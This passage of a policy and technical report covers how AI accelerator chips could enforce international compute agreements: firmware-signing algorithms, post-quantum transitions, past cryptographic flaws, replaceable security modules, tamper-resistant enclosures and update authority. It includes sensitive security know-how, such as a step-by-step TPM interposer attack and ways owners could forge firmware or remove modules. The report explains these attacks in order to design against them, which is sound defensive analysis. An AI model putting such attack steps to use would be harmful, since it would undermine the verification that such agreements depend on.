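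A lasting repair requires a different algorithm, but switching to an unused spare key may delay an attacker slightly. Caliptra's firmware files contain only a hash of each unused key, so an attacker cannot start breaking the spare key until the manufacturer releases firmware signed with it. That delay is useful if a key takes months to break, but almost worthless if it takes an hour.

### What a chip needs in order to change algorithms

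*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), defines cryptographic agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". For a computing system, these capabilities include being able to stop using a vulnerable algorithm. Adding a new algorithm does not make a chip safer if the chip still accepts the broken one.

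The chip first needs a way to distinguish old signatures from new ones during a changeover. Each firmware file, operating licence and attestation should therefore carry an identifier for its signature algorithm, or a format version number that implies one.

Replacing an algorithm also requires spare memory. Many current chips use ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that produces 96-byte signatures. ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of NIST's main new signature standard, produces signatures 48 times as long. These will not fit if the chip's designer reserved only 96 bytes for a signature.

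The new algorithm may need more processing power too. Circuits that speed up elliptic-curve arithmetic do not help with ML-DSA, so a small security processor may have to run it in software. The signing time also varies, because ML-DSA discards some candidate signatures and tries again. This could affect location checks. If the chip signs before it replies to a ping, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance that the landmark calculates.

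Finally, engineers must be able to add the new algorithm to the code that checks signatures. They can do this if the code is in firmware, but not if it is built into the circuitry. Barker and colleagues mention one exception, the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is sold.

Cryptographic agility matters partly because past changes of algorithm have been slow. NIST standardised the AES encryption algorithm in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST plans to phase it out completely by the end of 2030. An AI accelerator could begin and end its useful life during either transition.

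### The circular problem

Suppose a chip accepts firmware signed with algorithm A, and researchers break A. The manufacturer writes an update that checks signatures with algorithm B instead. The chip cannot check B signatures yet, so the update needs an A signature, which other people can now forge.

An owner who wants to escape the rules can therefore install forged firmware first. Rollback protection does not help, because the forger chooses the version number. If the forged firmware has the highest number the chip can record and raises the minimum version to match, the chip will reject every later genuine update.

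The manufacturer can avoid this by sending the update while A is still sound, but the chip must then stop accepting A. If the boot ROM contains only the code for A, it will keep accepting A signatures whatever the later firmware does. An attacker can wait until A breaks and then replace the updated firmware with a forgery. Barker and colleagues conclude that a secure-boot signature scheme must stay secure for the device's whole life.

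A designer can put two algorithms, A and B, in the boot ROM and add a fuse that switches A off. That allows one change of algorithm, but B has to be in the ROM when the chip leaves the factory, so the first check at start-up can never use an algorithm invented later.

A chip's attestation key must also be replaced if its algorithm is broken. The secret in the chip's fuses is a random number, so new firmware can use it to derive a key for a new algorithm. The verifier then needs proof that the new public key belongs to that chip. The chip could sign the new key with its old one, but only while the old algorithm is secure, because afterwards anyone could forge that signature. It is safer for the manufacturer to certify a key for each algorithm at the factory.

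### Hash-based signatures for the fixed check

Where hardware cannot be updated, Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative version of each cryptographic function. For the boot ROM, that suggests using hash-based signatures such as LMS (Leighton–Micali signatures), which rely on hash chains, as AMD's versioned keys do.

In one common version of LMS, the signer hashes the firmware and writes the result as 48 digits, each from 0 to 15. The signer has a secret random number for each digit, and hashing that number 15 times gives a public value. To sign the digit 4, the signer hashes the secret number four times and reveals the output. The chip hashes that output 11 more times and checks that it gets the public value.

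A forger can turn the 4 into a 5 by hashing the revealed number once more, but cannot turn it into a 3 without reversing the hash. To prevent forgers from raising digits, the signer also signs a three-digit checksum that gets smaller as the message digits get larger. Raising a message digit would require lowering a checksum digit, which means reversing a hash.

These 51 chains can safely sign only one file, since a second signature would give a forger more numbers to work from. LMS therefore prepares many sets of chains and joins their public values in a tree of hashes, with a single public key at the top. A tree with 15 levels has 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 sets, enough for a firmware release every day for almost 90 years. The signer has to record which sets it has used. If a technician restores the signing machine from an old backup, it might use a set twice.

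LMS has the advantage of depending only on a hash function, while other signature schemes also depend on a second mathematical problem being hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind elliptic curves and RSA, an older scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist such a computer. One of them, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. LMS is also post-quantum, because no known quantum method reverses a good hash function fast enough to be practical.

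LMS is a poor choice for operating licences. A regulator that issued weekly licences to 100,000 chips would sign about 14,000 a day and exhaust a 15-level tree in a little over two days. A 25-level tree would last about six years, but the regulator would have to keep a perfect record of which of its more than 33 million one-time keys it had used. ML-DSA has no such limit. The code that checks licences can also be in updatable firmware, so engineers could replace ML-DSA if it were broken.

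### Requiring two signatures

A second protection is to sign each firmware file with two algorithms from different mathematical families, such as ECDSA and LMS. This helps only if the chip requires both signatures, so that an attacker who breaks ECDSA still needs to forge the LMS signature. If the chip accepts either one, an attacker needs to break only one of the algorithms, so adding the second makes the chip easier to attack.

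Suppose each algorithm has a 5% chance of being broken during the chip's life, and the two risks are independent. The chance that an attacker can forge firmware is:

- 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% if the chip requires both signatures
- 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75% if it accepts either
- 5% if it uses only one algorithm

The risks will not be fully independent. The same discovery might break two lattice schemes, and a flaw in a hash function they share could undermine both.

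Requiring both signatures also solves the circular problem as long as one algorithm survives. If ECDSA breaks, the manufacturer can still send a trustworthy update that adds a third algorithm to the firmware, because nobody else can produce the update's LMS signature. The boot ROM will still require an ECDSA signature, which no longer adds protection but does no harm.

Requiring both signatures makes losing a key more dangerous. If the manufacturer loses either private key and has no spare, it can no longer release updates, whereas a chip that accepts either signature could continue with the other key. Manufacturers may also be tempted to accept either signature during a changeover so that older files still work. But in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) warns that systems that check identity are secure only once they no longer trust any vulnerable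 keys.

### What larger signatures mean for boot ROM and fuses

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Fuse bits needed to store one public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 768 |
| LMS (192-bit hash, 15 levels) | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 384 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 20,736 |

Storing four ML-DSA-87 keys directly in fuses would take almost 83,000 bits. Caliptra instead stores a single hash of the whole list of keys, which takes 384 bits whichever algorithm the manufacturer uses.

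The longer signatures add little to a firmware file, which may be hundreds of kilobytes long. The checking code is a greater concern because mistakes in the boot ROM can't be fixed. To check an LMS signature of this size, the boot ROM computes about 400 hashes on average, using a function it already needs for measuring firmware. ML-DSA requires new arithmetic and more working memory. Designers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a mathematical one, to prefer LMS for the first check.

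### What current designs and rules specify

Caliptra requires two signatures. The first is ECDSA P-384, and the manufacturer uses a fuse setting to choose LMS or ML-DSA-87 for the second. Caliptra also gives each chip an ECDSA identity and an ML-DSA identity, so a verifier can stop relying on one without enrolling the chip again.

OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip pairs the smaller elliptic curve P-256 with SPHINCS+, a hash-based scheme that does not require the signer to record which keys it has used. In the version OpenTitan uses, signatures are 7,856 bytes long, but the public key is only 32 bytes, so the chip can store whole keys in one-time memory. A setting in that memory determines whether the chip checks the SPHINCS+ signature, and if the check is off, the chip relies entirely on P-256.

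The most influential timetable is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2022 for systems that handle classified or military information. For signing firmware, it allows ML-DSA-87, LMS and the related hash-based scheme XMSS, but not SPHINCS+. The NSA asked vendors to support and prefer these algorithms by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the wider federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

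These rules do not cover commercial AI clusters, but a manufacturer that sells to both markets has a strong reason to build one compliant chip for both. A chip designed in 2027 may therefore have post-quantum firmware checks even if no AI agreement requires them.

### Two flaws in Infineon's chips

A sound algorithm can have a faulty implementation. Two flaws in the German chipmaker Infineon's cryptographic code had very different outcomes, largely because of what device makers had planned for.

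In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's software for generating RSA keys. The software used prime numbers with a hidden pattern, which made it possible to compute some private keys from the public ones. The team estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and access government services.

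Estonia suspended the affected certificates in November 2017 and let people update their cards from home or at a service point. The cards already supported elliptic curves, so the update could replace their RSA keys with P-384 keys. The update did not rely on the flawed RSA keys for its own security, because the issuer managed the cards through a channel protected by secret symmetric keys, which the flaw did not expose.

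In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code. The time taken by one step of signing varied slightly depending on a secret number. With about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes' access to an opened device, an attacker could record its electromagnetic emissions and later work out the private key.

The flaw affected YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7. These are small security keys for logging in to accounts. Yubico, the maker, had replaced Infineon's code in version 5.7, but customers could not install it on keys they already owned because Yubico makes its firmware impossible to update so that attackers cannot alter it. Owners of older keys could only accept the risk or buy new ones.

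NinjaLab found that the EUCLEAK flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification reviews. The elliptic-curve code that Estonia switched to in 2017 may therefore have contained it too. The switch was still worthwhile because an attacker could exploit ROCA remotely from a public key, but needed the card itself to exploit EUCLEAK.

A flaw like EUCLEAK can leak the private key that a chip uses to sign attestations, through the timing or emissions of the signing code. The signature check in the boot ROM is not exposed to this kind of flaw because it uses only public information. This is another reason to keep the signing code in updatable firmware.

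### The findings of November and December 2026

Two separate sets of discoveries involving AI companies have recently changed the outlook for these algorithms. Anthropic published the first on 30 November, in papers about lattice cryptography. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on structured lattices, the kind of lattice used in ML-DSA and its encryption counterpart, ML-KEM.

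Anthropic had shared the results with several cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks when applied to NIST's standards. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. The attack gains its advantage as the blocks in a structured lattice grow, but ML-DSA and ML-KEM keep the block size fixed at 256 and increase security by adding blocks.

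The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but it is not yet clear whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. The panel advises people to keep adopting the standards at the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. Anthropic found no faster attack that runs on ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, though these are less efficient.

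On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), had come out only in October. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST now plans to release a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

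The second set of discoveries is secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other American bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed it and that it affected some cryptographic systems already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

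Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA tells organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. It allows P-384 and 3072-bit RSA for the most trusted keys in updated systems. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

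*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) offers an innocent explanation for part of this. The NSA may make an exception for 2048-bit RSA because some old equipment supports nothing better, and it may know of no equipment similarly limited to P-256. But Garrett finds the worrying explanation more plausible because Google's Chrome is about to stop trusting P-256 keys in certificates used to verify other certificates, while still trusting 2048-bit RSA there. Soghoian says the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers also use "broken" for attacks too expensive to carry out. No government has confirmed any of this.

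The NCSC has not changed its timetable, which calls for the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that agility should be an important part of the transition, and the NCSC wrote in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". A year earlier, Barker and colleagues wrote that algorithms rarely fail without warning. That may be true of the past 50 years, but it is no longer a safe assumption for a chip that will be in use in 2032.

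### What this means for a chip with one fixed algorithm

If Valsorda is right, a chip whose boot ROM checks only P-256 signatures already has a permanent flaw. Anyone who could carry out the attack could sign firmware for the chip, and no update could make the boot ROM reject it. The H100 signs its attestations with P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap, but a large quantum computer would break that too. Older trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers, have a similar problem. Garrett writes that most of those more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256.

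Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and describes it as "the domain of national security". This official reassurance is less comforting for a chip verifier than for the public, because in an agreement between rival states, the chip's owner may have the help of a national security agency.

The danger from a broken algorithm depends partly on how much the attack costs. Garrett reasons that a weak key inside a security chip may still be safer than a strong key on a disk, provided that breaking the algorithm costs more than physically extracting the key. This reasoning holds for an accelerator's attestation key, but probably not for the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. If breaking one key cost $50 million, nobody would spend that to impersonate a single accelerator. But an owner of 10,000 accelerators could break the firmware-signing key for $5,000 per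 chip, much less than the price of the chips themselves.

Secrecy about broken algorithms is a further problem for rivals who rely on the same chips. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings. The United States might then learn that a chip's algorithm was broken while China still trusted the chip's attestations, or the reverse if a Chinese laboratory made the discovery. Requiring two signatures from different algorithm families would reduce this risk, because a secret break of one family would not be enough to forge an attestation.

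Buyers can still avoid some of this trouble. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA warned in its December advice that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. For a new accelerator, the most cautious choice available in Caliptra is probably ECDSA P-384 with LMS. ECDSA may provide no security by the end of the chip's life, and the firmware check would then depend on the second algorithm alone. Anthropic's results give some reason to prefer LMS to a structured-lattice scheme for that role.

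### The costs of agility

Supporting more algorithms requires more code, and Barker and colleagues warn that complexity creates more chances for bugs that attackers can exploit. Rarely used options are a particular risk because they get little testing.

A choice of algorithms also allows downgrade attacks, in which an attacker makes a system use the weakest one it supports. In the 1990s, American export rules limited the encryption in products sold abroad to 512-bit RSA keys. Many web servers and browsers still supported these keys in 2015, when researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could make both sides use a 512-bit key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing.

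If a chip accepts either ECDSA or ML-DSA, a forger who can break ECDSA could label a malicious firmware file as an ECDSA one and sign it. Including the label in the signed data would not prevent this, because the forger could sign a false label too. The chip has to refuse ECDSA altogether, and a fuse has to record that change so that an owner cannot reverse it. If ML-DSA were then broken too, the chip would have no secure algorithm left.

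If a boot ROM always requires the same two signatures, an attacker has no choice of algorithm to manipulate. Firmware needs more flexibility for licences, attestations and location checks, but the verifier can reject any message signed with a retired algorithm. Barker and colleagues advise developers to remove an algorithm completely once it is no longer allowed.

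## Does putting the mechanism on a separate module make flaws easier to fix?

A boot ROM that can check signatures only with a broken algorithm cannot be repaired, but if it is on a separate module, a technician can replace the module with a corrected one. The replacement has new circuitry, new fuses and a new secret for signing attestations. It does not fix flaws in the accelerator, including any flaw in how the accelerator recognises its module.

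### Where the mechanism could go

The table draws mainly on Petrie and Aarne's comparison of several places to put a guarantee processor. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon mounted in the same package as the main die. The datacenter secure control module (DC-SCM) is a plug-in board that holds a server's management and security functions.

| Location | What it can observe | How to exchange it | How an owner might bypass it |
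|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Almost everything, including memory and instructions | Replace the accelerator | Alter circuits inside the chip, or exploit its firmware |
| Chiplet | Data entering and leaving the die, or memory contents | In practice, replace the whole package | Open the package and tamper with the connections |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and accelerator memory if the accelerator permits it | Swap the card | Fit an ordinary card, or keep the work off the network |
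| DC-SCM | Power use and other board readings, possibly accelerator memory | Swap the board | Feed it false readings |
| Plug-in card | Accelerator memory, if the accelerator permits it | Swap the card | Unplug it, or falsify what it reads |

The locations easiest to reach physically give the least reliable view of the chip. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors on the die, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the GPU. Signals that never leave the die are very hard to falsify, but outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip.

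Designers created the DC-SCM partly so operators could replace security hardware without replacing the motherboard. It has little effect on the accelerators' speed, so a new version would disrupt the owner least, but the main flow of data does not pass through it. A plug-in card could use one of the eight storage slots in each tray of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read accelerator memory directly, but its confidential-computing mode currently blocks this, so Nvidia might have to change that mode first.

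Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Amazon already fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, and it uses similar cards to isolate customers from one another. The card can read whatever one server sends to another, but not the traffic between the 72 accelerators inside the rack, which use a faster direct connection called NVLink. A job that fits in one rack could therefore escape monitoring unless the card also reads memory.

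Some server boards have a separate root-of-trust controller, such as the Microchip device beside some H100s, which makes it harder for a remote attacker to install altered firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, assumes that an attacker with physical access can bypass such a controller, for instance by taking over the connection through which the processor loads its firmware. A controller soldered to the board is also harder to replace than one on a DC-SCM.

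Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted guarantee processors could be in service within two to four years if they prove easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new accelerators. Retrofitting matters most for countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips.

### What an exchange would cost

With one module per server of eight, 100,000 accelerators would need 12,500 modules. If a module costs $500 and an accelerator costs $30,000, the modules would cost $6.25 million in parts, and replacing the accelerators would cost $3 billion. These prices are assumptions, as are the others in the table.

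| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | $500 per server | $6.25 million |
| Labour | One hour per server at $100 | $1.25 million |
| Downtime | Four hours per server, at $2 per accelerator per hour | $0.8 million |
| Inspection | Two inspectors for one hour per server, at $150 each | $3.75 million |
| Total | | $12.05 million |

The total is about 0.4% of the price of new accelerators but depends heavily on which module is used. The NVL72 has roughly one network card per accelerator rather than one per server. At an assumed $2,000 each, 100,000 new cards would cost $200 million.

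Downtime could cost nearly as much. The table assumes each server stops only for its own exchange while the others keep working. If 50 teams each exchanged eight modules a day, the work would take about 31 days. A verifier who believed the owner was exploiting the flaw might demand that every accelerator stay off until the last module was in place, which would cost about $150 million in lost use.

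These figures leave out the design of the new module. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. Correcting an existing design should take less work, but the owner can keep exploiting the flaw until the new modules arrive. A module based on a field-programmable gate array would shorten the wait, because engineers could correct many circuit faults by reconfiguring it.

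### Removal and false signals

If a technician can remove a module to repair it, the owner can also remove it to escape the rules. This may not help the owner much if the agreement only requires verification, because each module could send a frequent "all OK" signal and inspectors could visit any server whose signal stopped. Enforcement is harder, because a state that openly abandons the agreement no longer cares about detection. It could remove every module and keep using the accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap out the guarantee processors in military systems, such as drones, during a conflict.

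An owner may not have to remove the module. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interim Report* that someone who intercepts accelerators before assembly could obtain chips that never had one. Obtaining chips without the mechanism is much harder when it is on the die, because the factory prints it together with the rest of the chip.

The owner can also leave the module in place and falsify the signals that reach it. The best evidence of how easily this can happen comes from trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips that store hashes of the software a computer has started and sign reports about them. In many servers the TPM is a separate chip, and the processor sends it the hashes over a short electrical connection. An attacker can insert a device called an interposer into that connection to read, block or replace messages. OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*,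 the summary of a firmware conference talk, says the equipment costs under $30 and that modular servers make such attacks easier.

The Trusted Computing Group describes how an attacker could hide an altered operating system, even on a machine that reports its software honestly:

1. The attacker lets the genuine TPM receive the first hashes, which are for approved start-up software.
2. Before the processor reports the altered operating system, the attacker redirects the connection to a second TPM, which receives the true hash.
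3. The attacker sends the genuine TPM the hash of an approved operating system.
4. The attacker reconnects the genuine TPM, which can now sign a report that the approved system is running.

The same danger would apply to a guarantee processor on a DC-SCM or a plug-in card, because an interposer could replay memory readings from a permitted job while the accelerator trained a forbidden model. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing several sources, such as network traffic, memory and power use, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently.

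### Cryptographic pairing

The usual defence against an interposer is to encrypt and authenticate the connection. In the Trusted Computing Group's scheme, the processor's firmware opens a secure session with the TPM, and can then detect a missing or altered message. A root of trust inside the processor's package also records the identity key of the TPM in use. A remote verifier checks that record, so it would detect an attacker's use of a second TPM. The processor and TPM do not need to be permanently paired, so an operator can replace the TPM and have the verifier accept the new one.

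The group nevertheless prefers to keep all measurements inside the processor's package rather than send them to a separate TPM. That avoids the exposed connection by relying on a part that nobody can replace. Even then, the guidance does not cover attackers who open the chip packages or steal the root secrets inside.

Remote checking is enough for attestation, but enforcing rules requires an accelerator that won't run without a valid module. At start-up, the accelerator could send the module a random number and check that a certified module signed the reply. The two could then set up an encrypted session with fresh keys, and the accelerator would halt if the session broke.

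Current accelerators already have many of the parts needed to link to a guarantee module. As Gu and colleagues describe, the H100's confidential-computing mode treats the connection to the server's main processor as untrusted. The GPU and its driver establish a shared secret at start-up and derive session keys from it. But this links the GPU to software on the main processor, and linking it to a guarantee module would require new firmware from Nvidia.

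In 2024, Petrie and colleagues still considered the secure pairing of separate components an open research question. If the accelerator's fuses hold the key of one particular module, nobody can replace that module. If the accelerator accepts any certified module, the owner can reinstall an old one that has a known flaw. The accelerator would therefore have to record a minimum module version, as it does for firmware, and somebody would have to approve each new module and its firmware.

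The pairing check also has to be in the accelerator. If the check is in firmware, engineers can correct mistakes in it, but a boot ROM flaw like the Tegra X1's would let an owner load firmware that skips the check, and replacing the module would not fix that. Pairing therefore reduces the amount of permanent code that the mechanism depends on, but cannot eliminate it.

### A place on the data path

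In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, which they call an interlock, data and instructions must pass through the module to reach the accelerator, so removing the module cuts the accelerator off. The module can also check the traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports, and can control which other accelerators this one exchanges data with.

A separate module protects only to the extent that the accelerator's traffic has to pass through it. A network card carries traffic between servers, but an owner can replace it with an ordinary card unless the accelerator is built to work only with a paired one. Work that stays within the rack does not need the card at all. Closing these gaps means moving the interlock nearer to the die, where it is harder to replace but has to handle much more data. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 128 gigabytes a second for the route to the wider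 network, 900 for NVLink and 3,000 for the accelerator's own memory. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 0.5%, 3% and 11% of the chip's computing power respectively.

An interlock may also need replacing even when it has no flaw, because faster accelerators will outgrow it. A device that only measures power can stay in service longer. But regular replacement helps the verifier, since owners who want full speed from new accelerators will need the new module.

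### Enclosures and seals

A physical enclosure can protect both the module and its connection to the accelerator. Stricter, tamper-responsive enclosures use sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in the wall, to detect a break-in, and then erase keys or destroy the accelerator.

Existing products protect small cryptographic processors, whereas an enclosure for an accelerator has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. An attacker can try to use the openings for air vents or coolant pipes. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, and they think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Nobody outside government seems to know what this would cost per device, which matters because an owner might need to open thousands.

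Enclosures also conflict with the purpose of a replaceable module. If a server's module shares an enclosure with its eight accelerators, and opening it destroys them, a $500 repair becomes a $240,000 replacement. The module could instead have its own small enclosure, but its connection to the accelerators would then be exposed and depend on pairing.

A tamper-evident seal around the whole server is probably the best compromise. Inspectors could break the seal, watch the replacement and apply a new seal. But servers often need attention for other reasons. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Not all of these would have required opening a server, but an owner could use a genuine fault as cover for tampering. Inspectors would have to attend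 repairs or review camera footage of them. Spare accelerators inside each enclosure could reduce the number of visits.

### The EU's smart tachograph

The European Union has already carried out a large compulsory replacement of tamper-resistant modules. A tachograph records when a lorry or coach is moving and when its driver rests, so officials can enforce limits on driving hours. Approved workshops install and inspect it. Drivers have long cheated by holding a magnet against the gearbox sensor, so that even a sound tachograph receives a false signal and records rest while the vehicle is moving.

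A 2020 regulation required a second version of the "smart" tachograph in vehicles working outside their country of registration. The European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State* gives deadlines of 31 December 2024 for vehicles with analogue or early digital devices and 18 August 2025 for those with the first smart version. The Commission estimated that each deadline would affect several hundred thousand vehicles. The new version records border crossings automatically, lets officials read data from the roadside and, according to RHA's *Smart Tachograph 2*, has stronger protection against tampering. It was not a repair for one particular flaw.

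Each exchange cost far more than the $964 per server in the data-centre example once lost working time is included. A British compliance firm quoted in the Institute of Transport Administration's *Smart Tachograph Version 2 international retrofit warning sounded* expected the workshop bill alone to be around £1,000. One workshop in the same article could do only two or three exchanges a day alongside its routine work.

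The programme began slowly. Devices were scarce in 2023, and IRU (2024), the road transport industry's international trade body, estimated that operators replaced between 0.4% and 2% of the older devices in the first six months, when a steady pace would have required 25%. The Commission had calculated that almost 80% of vehicles could get the new device at a routine inspection, but it worried that operators were not using those inspections to make the switch.

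On 18 December 2024, less than two weeks before the first deadline, member states agreed not to sanction operators without the new device until the end of February. The European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025) calls these two months an "educational learning period". The normal penalties included fines of up to €4,400 and the impounding of vehicles, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Continental urges operators to retrofit HGVs*.

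Compliance by the final deadline seems to have been high, but the published figures include no official count. In June 2025, IRU (2025) projected from a survey that 7.1% of tachographs in Portugal, 10.7% in France and 18.5% in Poland would still need replacing at the deadline. Two months later, IRU's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays* announced that operators had met it. Either many operators replaced their devices shortly before the deadline or the announcement overstated compliance. Operators could also lawfully keep older devices in vehicles used only for domestic transport, since the replacement duty applies to international transport (Norwegian Public Roads Administration, *New requirements applying to tachographs*).

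New modules would be easier to install in data centres than in lorries, because thousands of accelerators share one building. Installation could take only weeks, and delays would more likely come from a shortage of modules or from owners' lack of motivation. Replacement would be harder to enforce, because an accelerator can stay in its owner's building for its whole life, whereas a lorry without the right tachograph risks a roadside check whenever it crosses a border. The verifier would need inspectors with a right of entry, or operating licences that stop working with the old module.

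The new tachographs have also needed correction. The first deadline for new vehicles arrived before the EU's Galileo satellites could authenticate their position signals, so the European Commission allowed transitional devices that could not yet make full use of that feature. In July 2026, the Institute of Transport Administration's *Commission confirms Smart Tachograph Version 2 mandatory software update* (2026) reported compulsory updates for certain software versions of two models. Owners of devices already in use have until the next periodic inspection to install the updates. Inspections can be two years apart, so a lorry inspected just before the announcement could run the old software until mid-2028.

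## Who should be able to authorise an update?

Engineers can repair a verification mechanism with new firmware, a new key or a new module, but the chip must be able to distinguish an approved change from a forgery. The update authority is the person, firm, state or group whose approval the chip requires. A chip can check an update's signature and version number, but it cannot determine the new code's purpose. Whoever can authorise a repair can therefore also authorise firmware that bypasses the rules, leaks the owner's secrets or switches the chip off.

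A verifier will worry most about firmware that secretly lets the owner break the rules, while the owner will worry about firmware that enables spying or shutdown. The table compares four ways to assign the power to authorise updates.

| Whose approval the chip requires | Who can block a repair | Who can push through a harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
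| The manufacturer's, under government orders | The manufacturer or the government | The government, by ordering the manufacturer to sign |
| The manufacturer's and the chip owner's | Either of them | The two together, at the verifier's expense |
| That of any k of n states or other bodies | Any n − k + 1 of them | Any k of them |

### The manufacturer alone

Nvidia signs the firmware for its own GPUs, and a single signer can act quickly. In the earlier example with 90-day licences, removing the 14-day approval step would cut the longest exposure from 134 days to 120.

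If the manufacturer authorises updates, everyone else has to trust it. In 2025, China's regulators questioned whether they could trust Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

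The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua (2025), reported that the regulator summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because American experts had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), does not describe any particular backdoor. Geopolitechs estimated that the fine would likely be no more than 500,000 yuan, but a formal cybersecurity review could have cost Nvidia far more. After the American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to remove its chips.

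Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors for remote access or control. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, goes further and compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reber approves of monitoring and patching software, provided the customer knows about it and consents.

Even if the denial is true, it might not reassure a Chinese buyer, because it covers only the chips and firmware that exist now, and whoever authorises updates can add a backdoor later. The post also condemns "single-point controls", but a firmware-signing key held by one company is one.

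Nvidia has since become less insistent on consent. In November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud firms would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which would verify chips' identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This is consistent with the denial, since customers know about the tool and it cannot stop a chip from working. But customers who depend on Nvidia for chips may have little choice but to consent, and Chinese regulators can now point to an Nvidia product that supplies evidence to the American government.

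### A manufacturer under government order

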